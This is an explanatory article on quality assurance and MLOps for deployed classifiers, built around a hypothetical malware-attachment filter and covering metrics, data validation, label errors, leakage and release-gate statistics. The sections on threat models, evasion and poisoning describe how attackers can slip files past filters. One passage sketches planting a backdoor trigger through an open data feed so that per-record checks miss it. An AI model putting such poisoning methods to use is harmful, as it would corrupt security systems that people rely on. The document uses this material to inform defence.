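# Quality assurance and MLOps for deployed machine-learning classifiers, and the place of robustness testing

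## Classifiers, release pipelines and the meanings of robustness

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include spam filters and systems that mark payments as fraudulent or X-rays as abnormal. Many classifiers make huge numbers of decisions a day without anyone reviewing each one, so a fault can do a lot of damage before anyone notices it. Quality assurance is the work of finding such faults before and after release. MLOps, short for machine-learning operations, covers the practices and tools teams use to build, release, monitor and update models. Robustness testing is one kind of check within that work, and measures how well a classifier keeps performing when its inputs change, including when somebody changes them on purpose to fool it.

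### From score to decision

Most classifiers produce a score, often a number between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, from its course for developers, gives the example of two emails that a spam model scores at 0.99 and 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 is a poor default when one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other, or when one class is rare. If a score exactly equals the threshold, the Keras software library assigns the negative class and other tools may not, so two systems with the same model and threshold can produce different decisions.

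Call the class that the system is looking for (spam, say) positive and the other one negative. A true positive (TP) is then a positive case that the classifier flags, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a negative case that it wrongly flags, and a true negative (TN) is one that it rightly leaves alone. The basic measures are ratios of these counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags.
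- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of truly negative cases that it wrongly flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that really are positive.

A hypothetical filter for malicious email attachments scans 1,000,000 files a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. With a recall of 95%, it catches 950 of these and misses 50. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless files. Its precision is therefore 950 / (950 + 999), or about 49%, so slightly more than half of the files it quarantines are harmless despite the low false-positive rate.

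Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless here. The filter makes 1,049 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.895%. A filter that never flagged anything would make only 1,000 mistakes and reach 99.9%. Google's course gives a similar example, in which a class appears 1% of the time and a worthless model that always answers "negative" scores 99%.

Precision has a different trap, because it depends on how common the positive class is. If π is the share of files that are malicious, then

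precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)).

On a test set in which half the files are malicious, the same filter would have a precision of 99.9%. In a quiet week with 100 malicious files per million, its precision would fall to about 9%. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over from a test set to live mail as long as the files are of the same kinds, but precision also depends on the proportion of files that are malicious.

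Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. The table gives illustrative results for the filter at three settings.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Malicious files missed | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 98% | 0.5% | 20 | 4,995 | 16% | 99.50% |
| Chosen | 95% | 0.1% | 50 | 999 | 49% | 99.90% |
| Higher | 90% | 0.05% | 100 | about 500 | 64% | 99.94% |

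The highest threshold gives the best accuracy, although it lets through twice as many malicious files as the chosen one. This is because a missed attack and a delayed invoice each count as one error. The highest threshold also gives the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (0.75 against 0.64). To choose a threshold, somebody has to judge how many delayed invoices are as bad as one missed attack.

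### Where MLOps came from

Software teams already had ways to release often without breaking things. Under continuous integration, developers merge small changes frequently, and a server builds and tests the program each time. Continuous delivery extends the automation to release, so a version that passes its tests can reach users quickly. Both are central to DevOps, a movement to bring developers and the staff who run their software into one process. The textbook chapter *ML Operations* traces the name to Patrick Debois, a consultant who organised the first DevOpsDays conference in Ghent in 2009.

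*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, argues that machine-learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code plus a set of their own. It borrows the idea of technical debt, the extra work a team faces later because it built something quickly. The problems specific to machine learning are hard to see because they arise from the system as a whole rather than from any one piece of code. The learning code may be 5% or less of a mature system, and the rest moves data in and out of that code.

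Their best-known principle is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its input signals, so a change to one can alter the weight of all the others. If a model has adjusted to a signal that always reads too high, and another team corrects that signal, the model's predictions go wrong even though no one has changed the model. Similarly, if someone set the attachment filter's threshold by hand and the team then retrains the model on new data, the scores may shift so that the old threshold no longer gives 95% recall.

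*A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (Eken, Pallewatta and colleagues, 2024) dates the first proposal of MLOps to 2015, while *ML Operations* dates the word to around 2018, probably because the idea came before its name. There is even less agreement on what the word means. The review covered 150 peer-reviewed works and 48 from outside the academic press, such as company white papers and blog posts, and found eight types of definition. The most common, in 34 works, treats MLOps as continuous integration and delivery applied to machine learning. Another 32 works call it DevOps for machine learning, and 18 describe it mainly as a matter of culture and organisation. A company's claim to practise MLOps is therefore weak evidence about which checks it runs.

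### Why ordinary software tests fall short

A typical software test feeds a function an input and compares the result with the known right answer, which works because somebody has specified what the function should do. Sculley and colleagues point out that teams turn to machine learning in exactly the cases where nobody can write the desired behaviour down as program logic. A single wrong answer also does not prove a fault, because the attachment filter misses 5% of malicious files when it is working as intended. If passing a test meant catching all of 20 randomly drawn malicious files, a filter with 95% recall would fail about 64% of the time.

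A classifier can also get worse without any change to its code. Ordinary software tends to fail with an error message, but *ML Operations* stresses that a classifier's performance can decline gradually, without any alert, as the data it receives becomes less like its training data. The filter still returns a score for every file, but the scores are less accurate.

Ordinary tests are still useful. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide for engineers, recommends unit tests of the code that prepares inputs, along with checks that training error falls, that the model can memorise a few sample records, and that no calculation produces an undefined number. But these tests only show that the pipeline code runs, and a pipeline could pass all of them and still produce a filter that misses half the malware. Google Cloud therefore adds validation of the data, evaluation of the trained model's quality, and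 a separate decision on whether the model is fit to deploy. Sculley and colleagues argue that no set of tests before release is enough in a changing world, and that live monitoring must therefore be part of the system.

### The pipeline, stage by stage

For the attachment filter, the pipeline starts with a collection of files labelled "malicious" or "harmless". The labels may come from analysts or from existing antivirus products. The team cleans the collection and turns each file into features, which are measured properties such as its size or the number of scripts inside it. The team then splits the examples into training, validation and test sets, which are the output of the data stage.

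In the training stage, the team fits models to the training set, usually many of them with different settings, and uses the validation set to help choose one, the release candidate, to pass on to evaluation. The evaluation stage runs the candidate on the test set, which played no part in training or selection, and passes on measurements such as recall and false-positive rate.

A person or a rule must then compare those measurements with a standard to decide whether to release the candidate. The standard is most often the results of the incumbent model, the one now in service. A release gate is a rule that blocks the candidate unless it passes stated tests. Google Cloud advises checking segments of the data, called slices, as well as the overall figure, because a model can improve on average but get worse for customers in one region. For the filter, a slice might be all spreadsheet files.

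A candidate that passes goes into the model registry, a store of numbered model versions. A well-run pipeline also records the code, data and settings that produced the model, who ran the process, and how the model scored. The next stage receives one identifiable version and a pointer to the previous one, in case the team has to go back. Without these records, nobody can later tell which model let a particular file through.

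Release turns the registered version into a working service, which may be a server that answers requests, a phone app or an overnight job. Teams often send a new version only a small share of traffic at first. The release stage produces live decisions and, if someone has set up logging, a record of inputs and scores. Monitoring turns this record into statistics and produces an alert or a trigger for retraining. Retraining then repeats the earlier stages on newer data and produces a new release candidate.

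At the monitoring step of the loop, the filter's operators can see immediately how many files it flagged today, but they can't see its recall. The 50 malicious files it let through look just like the 998,001 harmless ones it let through until somebody opens them or an analyst checks them.

### Manual and automated pipelines

Google Cloud sorts organisations into three levels by how much of this process they automate. At level 0, everything is manual. Data scientists train a model in interactive notebooks and hand the file to engineers, who deploy it a couple of times a year. The engineers often have to rebuild the input-preparation steps for live use, which can cause training-serving skew, a difference between how data are processed in training and in service. For example, the filter might be trained on file sizes in kilobytes but receive them in bytes once deployed. Organisations at this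 level don't systematically log predictions, so a decline in performance can go unnoticed.

At level 1, the team deploys the whole training pipeline rather than just a model. The pipeline retrains the model on a schedule, on request, or when new data arrive, measured performance drops or the inputs change markedly. Automatic checks replace work that a person did before. If the incoming data break the expected format, the pipeline should stop and alert a person. If the format is intact but the statistics have changed, that is a reason to retrain. The same preparation code runs in development and in service, which removes one source of skew. The team still tests and deploys changes to the pipeline's code manually.

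Level 2 automates that as well. Each change to the pipeline's code triggers a build and tests. Google Cloud still leaves the analysis of data and models to people at this level, and lists the final deployment of new pipeline code to production as a manual step, so the process is not quite fully automated.

Google Cloud sells tools for moving up these levels, and it gives no figures to support its statement that level 0 is common, though it concedes that a manual process may be enough for models that rarely change. For quality assurance, the important difference is between levels 0 and 1. A data scientist who releases two models a year can notice odd results and hold a model back on a hunch, but a pipeline that retrains every night applies only the checks that someone has written into it. If only one person used to consider whether an attacker could evade a new model, the pipeline will not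 test for this unless the team adds a check that can block a release.

### Noise, drift and attackers

Engineers use "robustness" for several properties, and a test of one can pass for a test of another. Bayram and Ahmed (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*, cite a definition from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC: the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under any condition". Taken literally, no classifier has this ability and no test could establish it. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, offer something more workable. For them a robust model keeps its performance within an acceptable tolerance under *specified* changes to its inputs. The useful question is then which changes. (Recovery from a crashed server or a software bug is a separate matter,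 which Bayram and Ahmed call resilience.)

One meaning of robustness is tolerance of noise and corruption, such as when a mail server truncates an attachment, a scanner blurs a page, or a camera lens gets wet. These changes aren't aimed at the model, and a team can test for them before release by corrupting its own test files and measuring recall again.

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct labels. For example, an office suite may adopt a new file format, or a kind of script that used to signal malware may become common in ordinary documents. Owotogbe and colleagues group drift with noise, since neither involves malice. A release process needs to handle the two separately, because nobody can test a model today on next year's files. Tolerance of drift can be measured only in service, or estimated roughly by training a model on older data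 and testing it on newer data.

Resistance to an attacker differs from both, because the attacker chooses the change after seeing how the classifier behaves. Average performance under random changes is a poor measure of this resistance. Suppose a random harmless-looking edit to a malicious file gets it past the filter 1% of the time. That is an excellent result for random noise, but an attacker who can try 100 independent edits has a 63% chance that at least one works, and with 1,000 tries success is almost certain. Real attackers can also use each failure to choose the next edit.

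In security work, the categories overlap. Malware authors cause much of the drift that a malware filter faces by switching to file types it handles badly. Retraining helps once someone has labelled the new files, but it helps much less against an author who tests each new file against the current filter before sending it.

### Threat models, evasion and poisoning

A claim that a classifier resists attack means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attackers' aims into disrupting a service, making it give wrong results, and extracting private information. It lists capabilities such as controlling the training data, controlling the inputs to a finished model, and sending queries and reading the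 answers. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, with full access to the model, to black-box, with only the ability to send inputs and see outputs. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but they let a tester examine the worst case.

In one possible threat model for the attachment filter, the attacker wants to deliver a particular malicious program and can alter the file in any way that leaves the program working. They know nothing about the model, but they have a mailbox behind the same filter and can see which of their test messages arrive.

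The most important condition is that the program must still work. For images, testers usually cap the size of the change so that a person would still see the same picture. Such a cap works poorly for files, since an attacker can append a megabyte of padding without breaking the program, while changing one byte may stop it from running. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers who applied image-style attacks to network-security classifiers produced inputs that could not exist in practice.

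An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers demonstrated evasion against spam filters in 2004, about a decade before similar findings on image-recognition networks made the subject popular. Attacks in the field can be crude. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. The study excluded anything the detector had confidently passed, so it may have missed more sophisticated attacks.

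Poisoning happens earlier, in the training data or labels, and changes the resulting model. In 2008 researchers showed how to ruin a spam filter by sending it spam that contained many words from legitimate mail. After training on these messages, the filter began to flag legitimate mail as spam. The attacker does not need to control the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware classifiers, where anyone can submit files to a threat-intelligence service, which are then labelled by antivirus signatures or another external method. Automatic retraining gives attackers more opportunity, because data collected in service are used to train the next model.

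How much ordinary measurements reveal about poisoning depends on the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning is easy to detect. If it raised the attachment filter's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%, daily false alarms would rise from 999 to 9,990. Targeted poisoning aims at a few chosen cases. If it let through five files a day that the filter used to catch, recall would fall from 95% to 94.5%, which is easy to mistake for chance. A backdoor is even harder to find. The attacker teaches the model to misclassify any input that carries a particular trigger, such as a small patch in an image, and a test set without the trigger does not reveal the problem.

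## Checking the data before a model is trained

A test set can't reveal a fault that it shares with the training data, so teams check the data before training a model. Suppose the attachment filter's pipeline takes in 200,000 newly labelled files every night. Nobody can read that many, so software has to inspect them first.

### Comparing each batch with a schema

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes the system Google built to check data in TFX, its platform for running machine-learning pipelines. The paper reports that pipelines keep running when the data contain something unexpected. A column of file sizes in the wrong unit is still a column of numbers, so training finishes normally and produces a worse model. *Auto-Validate* (Song and He, 2021) mentions a language code that silently changed from "en-us" to "en-US". Software that compares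 text exactly treats the two spellings as different categories.

The usual defence is a schema, a list of what each field should contain. Part of the filter's schema might look like this:

| Field | Expected content | If a batch fails |
|---|---|---|
| File size | Whole number of bytes, from 1 to 50,000,000, never missing | Stop training |
| File type | One of 40 known types | Alert a person |
| Number of scripts | Zero or more, missing in at most 1% of files | Alert a person |
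| Label | "Malicious" or "harmless" | Stop training |
| Source | One of six approved suppliers | Set the records aside |

For each new batch, the software computes summaries such as the smallest and largest value of each field, the share of missing values and the share of each category. It compares these with the schema and reports every mismatch. A person must then decide whether the data or the schema is wrong. If 300 files arrive with an unlisted type because an office suite has introduced a new format, the data are fine and the schema needs a new entry. But if the person approves every new value out of habit, the check no longer keeps out bad data.

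Range checks miss some large errors. If a supplier starts reporting sizes in kilobytes, a file of 2,000,000 bytes is recorded as 2,000, and both numbers are within the allowed range. Comparing the batch with earlier ones would catch this, because the median size would fall by a factor of about a thousand. For categories, a simple measure of the distance between batches is the largest change in any one share. If PDFs go from 40% to 52% of the files and no other type moves by more, the distance is 0.12, which would trigger an alert if the limit were 0.05. A significance test works badly with 200,000 files in each batch, because a move from 40.0% to 40.5% is more than three standard errors, though hardly anyone would delay training for it.

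Hundreds of product teams at Google used the system, which checked several petabytes of data a day. Zinkevich and colleagues, who built it, report that it caught errors early, led to better models through better data, and saved engineers debugging time. They also saw teams pay more attention to data when developing models. Its wide use suggests that teams found it practical, but is little evidence of how many faults it missed.

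### Training-serving skew

Two versions of a feature can both satisfy the schema and still hold different values. Almeida, writing on the engineering blog of the digital bank Nubank, gives the example of a credit-scoring model with a feature called "num_transfers_last_day". In training, it counted a customer's transfers over the previous 24 hours. The engineer who rebuilt it for live use thought it counted transfers since midnight.

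Suppose a customer makes five transfers on Monday evening and applies for credit at half past midnight. The training code would count five transfers, but the live code would count none. Just before midnight they would have agreed almost perfectly, so a quick test then would have missed the problem.

To find such errors, the team logs the features behind every live decision with an identifier, then runs the training code for the same dates. It joins the two sets of records on the identifier and compares them. Almeida recommends tracking the share of exact matches, the average difference and the percentiles of the differences. In his sample charts, one day has 90% exact matches and another has 60%, but the average difference is larger on the first day. The percentiles explain this by showing that only the largest differences grew on the first day, which may mean a temporary fault in a few records.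 On the second day the whole range shifted, which usually points to a mistake in the logic.

The join must also keep records that appear on only one side. Otherwise the team won't notice if a model trained on customers' first loans is also scoring their later ones. The team can make the same comparison for a new model before it makes any decisions by using a shadow deployment, which runs the model on live inputs without acting on its outputs.

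Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* recommends avoiding the problem by training on features logged from the live service, or by sharing code between training and service where that isn't possible. It also warns about features drawn from a table whose values change. Suppose the attachment filter uses the number of complaints about a sender. When a malicious file arrives from a new sender, the count is 0, but by the time the team assembles the training data, it may be 40. The filter then learns to rely on complaints that won't yet exist when it has to classify a new sender's file.

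### Checking the labels

A schema can confirm that each label is an allowed value, but not that it is correct. Because malicious files are rare, a small error rate in the labels does as much harm as the filter's own small error rate did to its precision. Suppose labellers wrongly mark 0.1% of the harmless files in the filter's daily million as malicious. That adds 999 false "malicious" labels to the 1,000 true ones. A perfect filter would then flag only about half of the files labelled malicious, so its measured recall would be about 50%.

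One check is to have two or more people label the same files and see how often they agree. Raw agreement looks high when most files are harmless, so teams often report kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two analysts each mark 10% of files as malicious, they would agree on 82% of files by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A low kappa often means that the instructions are vague. A high kappa does not guarantee that the labels are correct, because two analysts who follow the same wrong rule will also agree.

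Another check is an audit, in which an expert relabels a random sample. If 30 labels out of 1,000 are wrong, the error rate is about 3%, give or take one percentage point. The team should sample the rare class separately, or the audit will contain hardly any malicious files.

Software can help choose which labels to check. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm that flags examples where a model's prediction conflicts with the label. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged example, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. In ImageNet, a photograph collection long used to compare image classifiers, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 validation images, or about 6%. Across ten well-known datasets, the average error rate was estimated at 3.3%, which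 is a lower bound because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag. On average, only 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, so automatically changing all of them would have damaged nearly as many labels as it fixed.

The algorithm is weakest when labellers keep making the same mistake. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven student volunteers spent about two years checking all 400,000 labels in a standard collection of scanned business documents. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, with rates from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. Most of the relabelled letters were memos. A model trained on such data learns to call these memos letters, so its confident predictions agree with the wrong labels. LayoutLMv3, a leading model, gave the original label on 76% of the 1,166 test pages whose labels the reviewers changed. This helps explain how models can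 score as high as 98.8% on a benchmark in which a tenth of the labels are wrong.

An earlier audit of a sample of 16,000 training documents had slightly understated the problem, putting the error rate at 8.1%, while the full review found 9.0% on the same measure. Larson and Leach suggest that people who read a whole category notice patterns they would miss in a sample. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and Kondermann (2025) found that even the best automated methods missed up to 66% of label errors in datasets that mark objects within images.

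### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage makes a model look better in testing than it will be once deployed, typically because the test examples, or information about them, were used in training. It is common even in published research. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected 20 papers from 17 scientific fields that documented errors in the use of machine learning. The errors affected 329 papers, and every field had cases of leakage.

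Duplicates shared between the training and test sets are the simplest way for measured accuracy to end up too high. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 files, 300 of which also appear in the training set. If the filter classifies 297 of the duplicates (99%) and 560 of the 700 new files (80%) correctly, its measured accuracy is 85.7%. It would pass a release gate set at 85%, even though its accuracy on new files is only 80%.

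Many teams look for duplicates by comparing file hashes, short codes computed from a file's exact contents. This often fails for malware. Two Android apps with identical program code can have different hashes because their signing certificates and version strings differ. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examines collections in which each program appears as an image made from its bytes. MalNet-Tiny's creators had already removed repeated file hashes from their collection, but 14.9% of its test images were still pixel-for-pixel identical to a training image, and 36.2% had at least a near-copy in the training set.

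When Larson and Leach removed near-copies from the training set and retrained, accuracy at naming the type of malware fell from 78.7% to 70.3%. The smaller training set did not cause the drop, since refilling it with duplicates of its own images did not raise accuracy. In another collection, Malimg, about a third of the test images had a near-copy in training, but removing the copies lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Because the effect varies so much, a team has to measure it on its own data.

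Repeated files can still belong in a test set, because attackers send the same file to many people and a live filter therefore receives files that were in its training data. A test set with realistic repeats can estimate how much of the daily traffic the filter classifies correctly, but the team needs a second result on new files alone to judge how it will handle the next attack.

Training and test data can also overlap in time. A random split puts some of March's files in the training set and others in the test set, so the filter is trained on examples of the same malware it will be tested on. Google recommends testing a model trained on data up to 5 January on data from 6 January onwards. Larson and Leach tried this with the MOTIF collection, training on malware that had appeared by January 2020 and testing on later samples. Accuracy at naming the malware family was 20.6%, against 45.4%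 for random splits with the same number of samples per family. Part of the gap comes from having fewer near-copies and part from changes in the malware itself, and the experiment can't separate the two. The lower figure is the better guide to how a filter will perform next month.

The third route is preparation that uses all the data before it is split into training and test sets. Suppose a team has 100 malicious and 100 harmless files and considers 10,000 byte patterns, each of which occurs in half of all files and is unrelated to whether a file is malicious. By chance, nearly 30 of the patterns will be at least 20 percentage points more common among the malicious files. If the team picks these as features and then splits the data, the patterns will seem to work on the test files too, because the team used those files to select them. The remedy is to split the data first, then select features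 and calculate averages and other settings from the training set only.

In *Your ML model passed every test*, Pandey (2026) suggests asking three questions before any release: how the team built the test set, where the time boundary lies, and what fraction of test examples are near-duplicates of training examples. He argues that a team that can't answer these briefly has no real test set.

### Which poisoning these checks can catch

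A schema check stops poisoned records that have impossible values or come from an unapproved source. *Data Quality Awareness* (2024) adds two steps. The first is to remove duplicates, which limits an attacker who floods the data with copies. The second is to detect outliers with methods such as Isolation Forest, which divides the data with random cuts and treats a record as unusual if few cuts separate it from the rest.

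Checks on individual records can't catch an attack in which no individual record is wrong. For example, an attacker could add 200 harmless documents to the nightly batch of 200,000, each containing the same rare but innocent-looking macro, which may then become the trigger for a backdoor. The files satisfy the schema, come through an approved threat-intelligence service that is open to anyone, and shift the share of any file type by at most 0.1 percentage points. An audit of 1,000 random labels would include about one of them, and the auditor would confirm that "harmless" is correct.

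Data from a trusted source can still be poisoned. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) cites work by IBM's X-Force security team, which found that attackers with valid credentials could poison training data on widely used commercial platforms, including Azure Machine Learning and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. An attacker with such access may also be able to edit the schema.

### Tracing and undoing a bad batch

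Since some bad data will get through, the team needs to be able to remove it later. Versioning keeps each state of the dataset, so the team can go back to an earlier one. Provenance records show where each batch came from, when it arrived, who or what labelled it and which checks it passed. *Towards Secure MLOps* also relays advice to combine provenance tracking with strict access control and full logging. Nobody who can change the data should have access to the logs, or an intruder could alter both.

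Suppose the team learns on 20 March that one supplier's files have been unreliable since 3 March. If it has good records, it can list the affected batches and every model trained on them, put the last unaffected model back into service, and retrain without the bad files. Otherwise, it may have to throw out everything that has arrived since 3 March, including good files from the other five suppliers.

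The model registry must also record which earlier model each version started from. To save time, many pipelines start each night's training from the previous night's model instead of from scratch. A model from 19 March may then carry the effects of files from 3 March even if none of those files were in its training batch. Deleting the files and running the next nightly update would leave the damage in place, so the team has to restart training from a model that predates them.

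## Testing accuracy and behaviour before release

To decide whether a release candidate should replace the deployed model, a team usually compares both models' results on files that neither was trained on.

Retraining can shift the scores, so a fair comparison needs a separate threshold for each model. At the current model's threshold, a candidate that scores every file slightly higher would catch more malware and raise more false alarms, even if it were no better at distinguishing malware from harmless files. The team can avoid this by setting each threshold on validation data so that both models flag 0.1% of harmless files, and then comparing recall on the test set.

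The test set should also play no part in choosing the candidate. Suppose a team trains 20 models that all have a true recall of 95%, and measures each on 2,000 malicious files. If their errors are independent, the highest measured recall will be about 95.9% on average. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often such luck leads to a pointless or harmful update when every update that scores better on validation data is accepted. Across five collections of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates performed the same as or worse than the old model on data that Sunaryono had set aside from the start. The share was 38% to 64% among updates that had gained half a percentage point or less in validation, and at most 4% among those that had gained more than two points.

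Sunaryono's alternative is to split the labelled data into three parts, choose an update using two of them and test it on the third, then rotate the parts. The method accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set minimum, which cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. These experiments used at most 1,800 labelled records to choose and test each update, so luck would matter less with a much larger test set.

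### Testing on later data

Test results on newer files depend on how much newer the files are. For *EMBER2024* (2025), a public collection of 3.2 million files, Joyce, Zak and colleagues put files from the first 52 weeks in the training set and those from the next 12 in the test set. A standard model caught 94.48% of the test set's malware at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The results are much worse over several years. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on Android apps from 2013 and 2014. The best one missed 1.7% of malware in held-out months from those years, 51% from 2016 and 2017, and 64% from 2018 to 2025. Its false-positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3% over the same periods, so users would have seen fewer false alarms while the detector was missing most of the malware.

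The time gap between training and test data should therefore match the gap in service. If labels take a month to settle and the team retrains every month, the filter will always classify files one to two months newer than its newest training data, so the test files should be that much newer too. *DRMD* (2025), a study of malware detection, adds that all test files should come from the same period and include a realistic share of malware.

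Testing a classifier on data split at a single date can mislead. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) compared two Android malware detectors over many split dates, scoring each from 0 to 1 on its performance over the following months. DREBIN averaged 0.72 and DeepDREBIN 0.70, but the standard deviations across dates were 0.06 and 0.10, so either could easily have come out ahead on a single date.

### The statistics of a release gate

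A test set is a sample, so measured recall differs from true recall by chance. For a recall of p measured on n malicious files, the standard error is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

With 2,000 files and a recall of 95%, the standard error is 0.49 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 94% to 96%. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends printing the standard error next to every result, which developers of language models rarely do.

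Suppose the team tests the incumbent on one sample of 2,000 malicious files and the candidate on another, and measures recalls of 95% and 94%. The standard error of the difference is 0.72 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a drop of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.4. The team can't tell whether the candidate is worse. If it really is one point worse, this test would detect the drop only about 28% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the team would need about 8,200 malicious files in each sample.

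Testing both models on the same 2,000 files works much better. In this illustrative result, the recalls are again 95% and 94%:

| | Candidate catches | Candidate misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent catches** | 1,860 | 40 |
| **Incumbent misses** | 20 | 80 |

The candidate fixes 20 of the incumbent's errors and makes 40 new ones. McNemar's test uses only these 60 files:

(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.67.

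If the two models were equally good, a result at least this large would occur about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01). A slightly more cautious version of the test subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, giving 6.02 and p ≈ 0.014. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) uses that version, or an exact calculation when the models disagree on fewer than 25 items.

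The paired test detects a difference that the unpaired test misses because both models are tested on the same files, so the candidate cannot score worse just by receiving more of the difficult ones. The 80 files that both models miss and the 1,860 that both catch do not affect the difference, which depends only on the 60 files where the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and it would be unlikely for 40 or more of the 60 to favour the same model.

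The formula for the paired standard error, as given in *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), makes the gain visible. If b and c are the numbers of files that only one of the models gets right,

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

The paired standard error here is 0.39 points instead of 0.72, and the interval runs from a drop of 1.8 points to a drop of 0.2. The advantage of pairing shrinks when the models disagree on more cases. If the candidate fixed 90 errors and made 110 new ones, recall would again fall by one point, but the McNemar statistic would be only 2.0 and p about 0.16.

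All of these calculations assume that the files are independent, and malicious files often aren't. Suppose the 2,000 files come from 200 campaigns that each sent ten variants of one program, and the filter catches either all ten or none. The team then has only 200 independent results, and the interval around 95% widens from ±1 to ±3 points. Similarly, Miller found that the standard error on a reading test for language models, where several questions share a passage, tripled once the calculation allowed for the grouping.

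Measuring the false-positive rate requires a separate sample-size calculation. At a rate of 0.1%, a test set with 2,000 harmless files would produce about two false alarms, too few to distinguish the model from one with twice the false-positive rate. To measure the rate to within 0.02 percentage points, the team needs about 96,000 harmless files, though these are easier to find than malicious ones.

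### Who has to prove what

If a gate blocks a candidate only when the test shows a statistically significant drop, a worse candidate is more likely to pass when the test set is small. Suppose the team uses only 200 malicious files, and the candidate fixes two errors and makes four new ones. Recall again falls by one point, but p is 0.69, so the gate lets the candidate through.

In a non-inferiority test, the team decides in advance how large a drop in performance it can tolerate, and releases the candidate only if the whole plausible range for the change excludes a larger drop. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares this rule with one that blocks release only when it finds statistically significant harm. In a simulation with 32 slices of 512 examples each, the candidate was better on 31 slices but 2.2 points worse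 on the other, where the limit was 2. The significant-harm rule released it in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority rule in 2.6%. A candidate this close to the limit is the hardest kind to catch, so the 99.7% figure overstates how often the significant-harm rule would release a seriously damaged model.

The stricter rule requires more test data. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on real models that recognise handwritten digits, they kept the incumbent every time because they had too little test data to justify replacing it. For the attachment filter, suppose the two models disagree on 3% of malicious files and are in fact equally good. If the team tolerates a drop of one point, the candidate has an 80% chance of passing with about 1,900 malicious files. If the team tolerates only half a point, it needs about 7,400 for the same chance. With 2,000 malicious files and the half-point limit,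 a candidate with the same measured recall as the incumbent would fail.

Repeated attempts weaken either rule. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a team had 100 candidates, all slightly past the limit, and could release any that passed. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials, compared with 3.0% when the test allowed for the number of attempts. A pipeline that retrains every night and tests each new model on the same files has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore want teams to settle on a candidate before seeing the final test data, and after a failure to use either new data or a plan made in advance for repeated testing.

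### Slices

Overall results mostly reflect performance on the largest groups in the test set. In the EMBER2024 test set, 59% of the files are 32-bit Windows programs and only 1% are Linux programs. A model could get every Linux file wrong and lose just one percentage point of accuracy.

Joyce and colleagues report results for each file type. Across all types, their general model scored the harmless file higher in 0.3% of pairs of one harmless and one malicious file, but among Android apps it did so in 2.7% of pairs. A separate model trained only on Android apps reduced that to 1.3%. Someone who looked only at the overall result would not have seen that this improvement was possible.

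Slices are harder to test than the full test set because they contain fewer files. With 100 malicious files in a slice and a recall of 95%, the confidence interval extends more than four percentage points either way. Using many slices also makes a good candidate more likely to fail at least one. If it has a 90% chance of passing on each of 32 independent slices, its chance of passing on all of them is about 3%. A team has to choose a few slices that matter, collect extra files for the rare ones, or accept a wider tolerance for them.

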